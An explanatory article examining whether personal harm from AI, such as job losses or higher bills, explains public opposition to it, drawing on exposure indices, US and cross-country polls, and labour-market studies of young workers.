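# Does harm from AI drive public opposition to it? How attitudes toward AI track personal exposure to its effects

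## What would it mean for harm to drive opposition to AI?

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) can mean a negative overall judgement of the technology, or support for limiting, slowing or refusing it. Much of this opposition concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns found in very large collections of human work. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought generative AI to a mass public. By 2026 journalists were writing about a backlash.

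The usual explanation for the backlash is that AI harms people. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes it to worries that AI will take jobs, raise electricity rates, enrich the wealthy and damage the environment. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026), said of many Americans that "they're not convinced they're going to be the winners". The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, points to the AI companies' own forecasts of mass unemployment, employers and search engines that push AI on people who never asked for it, data centres, an older distrust of technology firms, and the concentration of wealth.

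These explanations are all plausible, but they differ on who opposes AI and why, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

### Whose harm, and when?

Most literally, the claim is about realised harm, meaning harm that a person has already suffered because of AI. For example, a translator loses work from an agency, or a household's power bill goes up after a data centre opens. If realised harm drives opposition, opponents should be concentrated among people who have been harmed, and those people's opinion of AI should fall after the harm.

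Feared harm is harm that a person expects AI to do to them in future. It could produce a lot of opposition even in a country where almost nobody had yet lost a job to AI. Opposition would then depend on what people expect, whether or not they are right. The self-interest explanation, that people oppose AI because it harms them or threatens to, covers both realised and feared harm.

A retired accountant with a secure pension and no data centre nearby may still oppose AI because of what it is doing to young graduates. Political scientists call this sociotropic concern, meaning worry about other people or society regardless of how one is affected personally. This is still a kind of harm explanation, but it doesn't predict any particular link between people's own losses and their opinions.

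Self-interest has a poor record of explaining political opinion, which is one reason to test it here rather than assume it. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) compared the effects of American voters' short-term self-interest with those of long-standing "symbolic" attitudes, such as ideology, on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing (the transport of pupils to desegregate schools). Measures of self-interest had very little effect on either policy preferences or voting. AI may be different because it is a newer issue and people have had less time to absorb a party's line on it.

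The rival explanation is that opposition is moral and would persist if the harm went away. Psychologists developed a test for this in research on genetically engineered food. Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, call opponents "consequence-insensitive" if they say a practice should be prohibited regardless of its risks and benefits. Their earlier paper, *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, called such people "absolutely" opposed. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to AI, using a question about whether opponents would change their minds if AI proved beneficial.

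This test faces a serious objection. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalysed the food data and argued that perceived harm predicted the supposed absolutists' moral judgements far better than disgust did. People who say they would object even to harmless AI may not believe that AI can be harmless. If so, the moral and harm explanations overlap, and a single survey question will not distinguish them.

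The harm explanation also becomes untestable if harm is defined too broadly. If irritation at an unwanted chatbot counts, then every opponent of AI has been harmed by definition. Researchers can test the claim only if they can establish the harm, such as a lost job, a lost commission or a higher bill, without first asking what the person thinks of AI.

### Three meanings of exposure

Most tests of the harm explanation compare people who are more and less "exposed" to AI. But researchers use that word for a score assigned to a person's occupation, for the person's own use of AI, and for a loss the person has suffered. Two studies can therefore seem to contradict each other about exposure when they have only measured different things.

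Occupational exposure is a score for how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a project led from OpenAI. They began with the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately the AI model GPT-4, then judged whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. On the scale the researchers mainly used:

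- a task scores 1 if the language model alone could do this;
- it scores 0.5 if someone would first have to build additional software on top of the model;
- it scores 0 otherwise.

The occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores. Tasks that the database classes as core to the job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

Massage therapy looks much more exposed to AI when one counts tasks rather than hours. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method and found that 44% of the occupation's tasks counted as exposed, after weighting for core tasks, even though a chatbot cannot give a massage. The exposed tasks include developing treatment plans, maintaining records and referring clients to other therapists. The paper estimates that all the exposed tasks together fill only about 16% of a massage therapist's working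 time.

Other choices matter just as much. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with newer models, gave those models more information about each job, and calibrated the result to records of actual AI use. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Even with the original 2023 ratings, the number of American workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million if tasks that need extra software get full credit instead of none. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit is right. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) add that analysts still use the 2023 scores to work out who is at risk, though the scores describe the AI of early 2023 and a list of American jobs.

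The biggest limitation for studying opposition, which Eloundou and colleagues stated at the outset, is that their measure does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure "is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages". Two paralegals could have the same score even if one gets through twice as many files and wins a raise while the other loses their job. A study that relies on the score will treat them as equally exposed, and if they have opposite opinions of AI, it may find no relationship between exposure and opinion.

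Workers with different job titles also differ in other ways, such as income and education. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a measure of exposure that counts a task only if an AI could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Compared with workers who had no exposure on this measure, the most exposed quarter earned 47% more and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. If the exposed group liked AI more or less, education or income might explain the difference.

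The scores also don't measure what workers expect, so researchers studying feared harm have to ask people about it directly. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (2025) asked British workers whether they expected to gain or lose from AI, and concluded that expert classifications of occupations could not explain the patterns in their answers.

Personal use, meaning how often someone uses AI and for what, is simpler to measure. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Christos Makridis's study for the polling company Gallup, treats frequency of use and the occupational score as separate variables. Using AI is not in itself a harm, and people may use it out of enthusiasm or because their employer requires it.

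A realised loss comes closest to the claim being tested, but it is the hardest harm to establish because someone must have lost something and AI must be the reason. A laid-off worker usually has only the employer's word that AI was responsible, and the employer may have its own motives for blaming AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts actually caused by overhiring or poor performance. People can also be unaware of losses that AI did cause. An illustrator cannot report losing a commission that a client never offered because an image generator did the work.

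### Why a correlation is not enough

If a survey found that people who report harm from AI dislike it more than everyone else does, harm might be the cause, but the same result could arise in several other ways.

Selection can create a link between exposure to AI and attitudes toward it simply because of who ends up exposed. People who already like AI choose to use it, so regular users would view it favourably even if using it had never changed anyone's mind. A similar problem arises with people who live near data centres. Developers look for places with land and power, and the people who live there may always have had different views from city dwellers.

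Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Two illustrators might each lose a third of their commissions in the same year. One already detested image generators and blames them, while the other has no strong view of them and blames the economy. A survey will record one person harmed by AI who opposes it and one unharmed person who does not, although both lost the same share of their work. In this case dislike of AI produced the report of harm, but the correlation would look the same if harm had produced the dislike.

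Survey results also depend on who answers. A questionnaire that a campaign group sends to its mailing list will reach people who have lost work and are angry about it. It will tend to miss their contented colleagues and people who lost work but weren't bothered by it. Such a survey can document what happened to its respondents, but it is a bad guide to how common the harm is and can exaggerate the link between harm and opposition.

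Panel surveys, which question the same people several times, deal with some of these problems. Makridis compares each worker with the same worker at another date, which removes the influence of stable traits such as personality or baseline optimism. A panel could also show whether the angrier illustrator disliked image generators before the bad year began. But it cannot separate the effects of things that change at the same time. If an employer announces cuts and a new AI tool in the same month, a worker may use AI more and grow gloomier without the AI use having caused the gloom.

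In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives what, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. This rules out both selection and reverse causation. But researchers can't ethically take away people's jobs at random, so they vary something milder, like a news story about automation or access to a chatbot. Experiments therefore provide much better evidence about the effects of fearing a loss than about the effects of suffering one. A change in belief may also have no further effect. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

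A natural experiment relies on an outside event that harms some people and spares others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. It offers the best chance of studying real losses, provided that nothing else affects the same people at the same time. Many studies of jobs have used the release of ChatGPT in this way, but Frank and colleagues call it a "faulty natural experiment". They found that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before the release and around the time that US interest rates started to climb. A study of opinion that attributed all of the later job losses to AI would therefore count some people as harmed by AI when they had lost their jobs for other reasons.

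### How much of the total could harm explain?

Even a perfect estimate of how much being harmed by AI changes a person's opinion would not show how much of the public's opposition comes from harm. The two quantities can be very different. The numbers that follow are invented.

Say AI has harmed 10% of people, and 90% of them oppose it. Among everyone else, 50% oppose it. Total opposition is then

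(0.10 × 90%) + (0.90 × 50%) = 9% + 45% = 54%.

If harm had no effect, the harmed 10% would oppose AI at the same rate as everybody else, and total opposition would be 50%. Harm therefore raises opposition by 40 percentage points among its victims, a huge effect by the standards of opinion research, but by only 4 points among the public as a whole. It accounts for about 7% of all opposition. AI has harmed one opponent in six, but more than half of those people would have opposed it anyway.

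Harm's contribution to opposition equals the share of people harmed multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If 10% are harmed, the contribution cannot exceed 10 points, even if harm turned all of them against AI. If half of the 40-point gap came from selection or reverse causation, the contribution would fall from 4 points to 2. If a badly recruited survey drew 40% of its respondents from the harmed group, it would show total opposition of 66% instead of 54%.

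Fear of harm can add more to total opposition than realised harm does because it can affect many more people. If half the population feared harm, and fear raised opposition among them by 20 points, it would add 10 points to the total. That is more than twice what realised harm added, even though realised harm had double the effect on each person affected.

This calculation may understate the effect of harm because it uses the 50% among unharmed people as the level of opposition that would exist if AI harmed nobody. Some of those people have a sister who lost her job to AI, or have read about someone else who did. If other people's losses turned them against AI, harm explains more than 4 points of opposition, and comparing harmed with unharmed individuals can't reveal the rest.

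## How many people oppose AI, and what reasons do they give?

In the United States, roughly four to six in ten adults judge AI negatively, depending on how pollsters ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. Polls that anyone can sign up for can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When pollsters asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

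### What a middle answer does to the totals

Three of the five pollsters let people give a middle answer. Pew Research Center, in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup, in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), reports a survey with Bentley University in which people could answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years and accepted "equal" as an answer. Quinnipiac University, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered no middle answer, and neither did the poll behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

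| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

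The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls give the best comparison of results with and without a middle answer, because both asked about harm and good. In Quinnipiac's poll, which had no middle answer, the negative share was 16 points higher than in Gallup's, the positive share was 25 points higher, and 11% gave no opinion. Those figures add up to the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer. This suggests that people in the middle lean slightly towards AI when that option is missing. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, by phone, some weeks earlier, but it is a reason not to count the middle group as opponents.

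Asking people to weigh concern against excitement also hides how many feel both. Quinnipiac University asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% of adults at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Someone could make opposition look large by quoting the 80%, or small by quoting the 17% in the ABC poll who called AI "extremely bad" for society.

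Occasionally a poll finds more favourable views of AI than unfavourable ones. Barrab, in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56% of registered voters told the polling firm HarrisX in July 2026 that they viewed AI favourably, against 36% unfavourably. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an NBC News poll of registered voters a few months earlier found 26% favourable and 46% negative. In the same NBC survey, 57% said that AI's costs outweighed its benefits. A neutral answer option can't explain the whole gap between the two polls, because even if every NBC respondent who took neither side had been favourable, the favourable share would have reached only 54%, with 46% still negative. The samples or the wording must differ in some other way. HarrisX's result looks like the outlier, since the five random-sample surveys all point in the opposite direction.

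More people support limits on AI than view it negatively. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39% expected its impact to be negative. So at least 29% of adults want more regulation but don't expect AI to do the country net harm. Even among people who use AI many times a month or more, 63% said there was too little regulation.

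### A flat total and a sharp turn among the young

Pew's question goes back to 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
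| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Over the same five years the share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% to 9%.

Concern rose only from 37% in Pew's 2021 survey to 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the start of August 2023. The last two surveys used identical wording, so a change of wording can't explain the jump. Pew had already dropped its 2021 wording, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as an example. The jump came in the first eight months or so after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for a chatbot to have cost many people their jobs. The largest shift on record therefore looks more like a reaction to hearing about the technology, or trying it, than to losses from it.

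Total opposition to AI has changed by no more than two percentage points since 2023, while AI has become much more capable and more common. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who use AI to research topics they are curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026. If harm that AI has already caused were the main reason for opposition, and the number of people harmed had grown along with the technology, opposition should have risen.

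But the flat total hides two large changes that roughly cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the youngest adults were the least worried group by a wide margin, and by 2026 only the over-65s were more worried. Small yearly changes within an age group mean little, since *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for adults under 30. A 16-point rise in two years is too large to be chance. Any explanation of opposition to AI has to account for both the rise in concern among the young and the fall among people aged 50 to 64.

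In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion in 2026 was almost the same as in 2023 in both Gallup's and Pew's surveys, but the dip in negative views between those years was nine points in Gallup's and two in Pew's.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of that difference. Pew asked how people feel about AI, while Gallup asked them to judge whether it does more good or harm. An office worker who finds a chatbot useful for drafting letters in 2025 may decide that AI does about as much good as harm, yet still feel more uneasy than excited about where it is going. Gallup would no longer count her as negative, but Pew still would. Because half the country is in Gallup's middle category, small changes in opinion can move many people into or out of the negative group.

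Gallup's and Pew's results are consistent for young adults. The share of under-30s in Gallup's polls who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Since the national figure barely changed over those years, older adults as a group must have become less negative, as they did in Pew's data.

Individuals can change their views even when the overall total stays steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. But the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Some of that shifting is noise, since people can answer the same question differently without having changed their minds, and the rest is real change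 that doesn't show up in national totals.

### The reasons people give

When people answer in their own words, the most common reason they give depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* analysed answers from June 2025 by the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high. The most common theme, mentioned by 27% of this group (about 15% of all adults), was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. In the same group, 18% mentioned false information and difficulty telling what is real, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other misuse.

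Pew doesn't mention jobs in its account of those answers, but they come first in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, which asked how people expected AI to change things in the next five years. About one in five of those who answered brought up lost jobs, automation or the concentration of wealth among AI's owners. Civiqs, in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), asked people why they thought AI was unsafe, so their answers were about safety, mainly inaccurate information, malicious use and weak regulation.

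The order of concerns changes again when surveys list possible harms. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs, and 51% on the accuracy of news and information online. People seem ready to agree that AI threatens their privacy when asked about it, although Pew's account of people's own answers doesn't single privacy out. Medical research was the one clear exception among Annenberg's 13 areas, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

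Young adults worry that AI will harm creativity and relationships as well as jobs. In Pew's 2025 survey, 61% of under-30s thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of over-65s, and 58% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40%. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

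Very little of this is about harm that people say they have already suffered. Pew invited answers about society, and its main categories don't record whether respondents had lost anything themselves. One respondent, a schoolteacher, worried about pupils' curiosity and critical thinking, a concern drawn from work rather than from a personal loss. In the Change Research poll, pessimism about AI's future effects was 14 points higher than concern about its present effects.

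The closest thing to a count of people harmed by AI is Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which the news site ran with the research firm Generation Lab and which covers Americans under 35. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the young adults surveyed said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Because that figure combines the two groups, it is compatible with a lot of direct harm or with very little. If AI had cost just 1% of young people a job, these losses fell at random, and everyone knew the job histories of 30 others, about 27% would truthfully answer yes. The figure also depends on people being right about why somebody lost a job.

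### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People who give a reason for disliking AI are usually sincere, but the reason can come after the dislike. Someone who dislikes AI in general may rate it badly on every issue a pollster asks about. The Annenberg figures fit this pattern somewhat. Adults under 30 were more negative than over-65s about jobs (69% versus 50%), the environment (67% versus 35%) and household utility costs (53% versus 25%), although older people were also more often unsure about utility costs. Young people are unlikely to have formed a more negative view of each issue independently.

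Widely shared concerns can't explain why some people oppose AI and others don't. Non-users and frequent users of AI were almost equally likely to expect bad effects on jobs (58% and 57%) and on privacy (68% and 69%). Yet 54% of non-users expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of frequent users. The groups differed more in the benefits they expected. For example, 72% of frequent users foresaw benefits for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

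Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's surveys, while overall concern about AI rose by one percentage point. If fear for the nation's jobs strongly increased concern, we would expect concern to have risen more, unless something else was reducing it.

These answers don't rule out personal harm as a cause of opposition. A designer who has lost clients may prefer to talk about what AI is doing to creativity, because a public concern sounds better than a private grievance. She may not know which influences her more. So even if people rarely mention personal losses, that is only weak evidence against the self-interest explanation. Their frequent talk of jobs is also only weak evidence for it.

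### Are countries with more AI more negative?

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Overall, more people expected AI to cost jobs than to create them, and concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

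Gallup's survey of 37 countries, published the same month, was more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them. The findings don't conflict, since a person can like AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. The pollsters also broadly agree on where people are worried. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries.

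That pattern might be because people dislike AI more where it disrupts more, since rich countries have more office work, which language models can most easily do. South Korea doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a rich country with a huge technology industry, and AI has affected it too. Yet Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans and half of Italians.

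Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on its 2026 survey of 32 countries, gives another example of pessimism that personal exposure doesn't easily explain. Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse, and were more pessimistic than most about the job market. But American workers were less likely than the global population to expect AI to replace them personally, and only 49% said it had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62%. Americans' pessimism may be due as much to a lack of benefits as to disruption. Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also among the more nervous countries, and they share a language and much of their media with the United States, as well as a type of economy. Ipsos points to distrust and to Americans' belief that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful.

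Comparing levels of disruption and negativity across countries can't show whether the people whose lives AI disrupts are the ones who oppose it, however well or badly the two match. Suppose AI has harmed 20% of people in one country, and half of them oppose it, as do 20% of everyone else. Total opposition would be 26%. In a second country, AI has harmed only 5% of people, and 80% of them oppose it, but so do 50% of everyone else, perhaps because they trust companies less. Total opposition there would be about 52%. The country with more harm would have less opposition, even though in both countries the people AI has harmed are 30 percentage points more likely to oppose it than everyone else.

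## Does fear of losing a job to AI track real job losses?

Far more American workers fear losing a job to AI than say they have lost one. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The sociologist Jeff Dixon commissioned a YouGov poll of employed Americans in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had already lost a job to AI (*How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*).

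Workers can reasonably fear job losses that haven't happened yet, so the gap doesn't show that they are wrong. But if fear tracks real losses, it should be strongest in the occupations and age groups where jobs are disappearing.

### What workers expect

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of fears and losses in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers asked workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, from 0 to 100%.

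| Group of workers | Average perceived chance of losing their job to AI within two years |
|---|---|
| All workers | 20% |
| Use generative AI at work | 25% |
| Don't use it at work | 18% |
| In more exposed occupations | 21% |
| In less exposed occupations | 16% |

Few workers think their chance of losing their job to AI is about one in five. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put it below 5%, so the other 47% must have averaged about 33% or more for the group's average to reach 18%. That average combines a large group who feel safe with a smaller one who are seriously worried.

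The 20% is also hard to reconcile with what workers say about job loss in general. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24%, which would leave very little for causes other than AI. Workers may have become more pessimistic since 2024, or people may give high numbers when a question names a specific threat. Gallup asked a less demanding question and found less concern. Makridis reports that in early 2026 about 19% of workers thought AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job, and in most waves only 3% to 4% thought it very likely within five years.

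The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the overall level, but AI users and non-users weren't asked about job loss over the same period. Hartley and colleagues left the question out of their first wave, put it only to users in the next four, and didn't ask non-users until March 2026. Even then, they excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. The 18% for non-users comes from that one wave, while users' answers go back to 2025. If fear was rising over that period, as Gallup's figures suggest, the seven-point gap between the two groups is probably too small.

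### Have exposed occupations lost more jobs?

If advertisements for accountants fell after ChatGPT's release, AI might be the reason, or the whole economy might have slowed. Hartley and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a method called difference-in-differences:

1. They divided the workforce into 85 occupational groups and gave each one an exposure score, using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
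2. For each group, they compared the months before ChatGPT's release with the months after it. They looked at the number of job advertisements, the share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month, and the share who left the labour force altogether.
3. They removed the change that all occupations had in common, such as a general slowdown.
4. They checked whether the change that remained was worse in occupations with higher exposure scores.

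For example, if advertisements fell by 20% for accountants and 15% for roofers, the method would attribute the shared 15% to the economy and the extra 5 points to the accountants' greater exposure. This works only if advertisements for the two jobs would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. As an equation, the test is

outcome = α + δ + β × (exposure × after) + error.

α is the occupation's usual level, δ is the change shared by all occupations in that month, and "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The number of interest is β, the extra change associated with exposure.

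Hartley and colleagues converted each occupation's exposure score into predicted adoption, the share of its workers expected to use AI. An increase of ten percentage points in predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer job advertisements, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8% to a small rise. It was also associated with a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the share of workers becoming unemployed each month, which is normally about 1.1%. Neither result could be distinguished from zero, and the effect on leaving the labour force was smaller still. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out".

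This is good evidence against a collapse in employment, but weaker evidence against a moderate extra risk for exposed workers. The margin of error for unemployment allows a rise of up to 0.37 points a month, which over two years would mean almost nine extra moves into unemployment per 100 workers. The central estimate of 0.14 points would mean more than three. Workers in more exposed occupations estimated their risk of losing a job at only five points higher than other workers did. If the two groups differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, the more exposed workers could be right about their extra risk and this test could easily miss it.

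The dates don't match up well either. The advertisement data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, but a worker who answered the question in March 2026 was predicting what would happen up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether workers are correctly forecasting losses or misjudging a technology that will mostly change jobs rather than eliminate them.

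The researchers did find a large effect when they replaced the 2023 exposure scores with Anthropic's, which reflect how people actually use AI. A ten-point increase in predicted adoption was associated with about 11% fewer job advertisements, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They discount this result because a company in trouble may both cut hiring and push its remaining staff to use AI, so the two could occur together without one causing the other. The objection is fair, but the 2023 scores also have a weakness, since they rate what AI could do in early 2023. The researchers found no significant effect on unemployment with either set of scores.

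Hartley and colleagues found no sign that job losses in exposed occupations had begun to diverge from those in other occupations before ChatGPT's release, but Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed jobs was already rising from early 2022. If Frank and colleagues are right, the test would tend to attribute some losses to AI that it didn't cause, which would make the test's failure to find a clear effect on unemployment more convincing.

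### Why people who use AI more worry more

Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with 3.2 points more perceived risk. The comparison was between workers in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education. Ten hours is a large difference, since the median user spent five hours a week using AI.

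Their explanation is that workers learn how replaceable they are by watching AI work. A programmer who watches a chatbot write a working program sees it doing her job, while someone who asks it to tidy up an email sees a tool that saves time. The tasks people use AI for provide some support for this explanation. Among users with below-median fear, 48% used AI for writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming (17% versus 13%) and for designing technology (19% versus 13%).

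The comparison of tasks is less convincing than the comparison of hours, because it doesn't hold occupation constant. Fearful workers are also more likely to use AI for equipment maintenance, though a chatbot can't repair a machine. And workers who use AI for writing aren't always less afraid. Secretaries and lawyers are both among the occupations that most often use AI for writing, but among those who used AI, secretaries put their risk at 28% and lawyers at 11%. These figures are rough, since the survey included only 26 secretaries and 69 lawyers, but they fit the idea that people become afraid when AI does the central part of their job, whichever task that is.

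Fear might also lead people to use AI. A worker who expects cuts may practise with AI to make herself harder to dismiss, or an employer planning cuts may tell everyone to use it. Makridis, using Gallup's panel, also found more fear among people who used AI daily or several times a week than among those who used it a few times a month or year. But this gap was much smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for feeling respected at work (by 6.8 points) and among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing (by 11.1 points). These differences held when Makridis followed the same workers over time.

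Workers seem to be judging what their employer would do with AI as well as what AI can do. If they were judging only what it can do, the quality of their managers should matter little, because a chatbot writes the same code for any employer.

Frequent AI users are more afraid of losing their jobs, but they have been losing them less often than other workers. Gallup estimated that American technology workers who used AI at least monthly had about a 6% probability of being laid off, compared with 18% for those who used it less, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). The difference was smaller in the workforce as a whole. HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* reports that 28% of employed workers were frequent users, compared with 22% of those who had lost their jobs.

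On this evidence, the workers who worry most about AI are not the ones employers have been laying off most. This doesn't show that using AI protects workers from layoffs. Employers may give AI tools to people they already plan to keep, and people who are eager to use new tools may differ in other ways that employers value.

### Jobs that never open

A company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Nobody is laid off, but people who would have been hired lose out. Hartley and colleagues' unemployment figures would miss most of these losses because they cover people who previously had a job.

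The strongest evidence of job losses to AI is for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for how individual firms were doing. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which follows millions of workers through June 2026, reports that the gap has widened to 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

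The 19% is relative to employment among less exposed young workers. If their employment had grown from 100 to 110, employment of exposed young workers would stand at about 89. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and it is largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human work. Where AI mostly assists people, employment has been flat or rising.

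Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive rather than causal. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They find no evidence of widespread job losses.

The unemployment figures for new graduates have been less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, by which time they thought AI use at work might be common enough to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people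 who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

Both findings can be true. If a graduate can't get a junior programming job and works in a café instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. If AI is the reason there was no vacancy, she has lost something because of it, but she may not know why nobody hired her.

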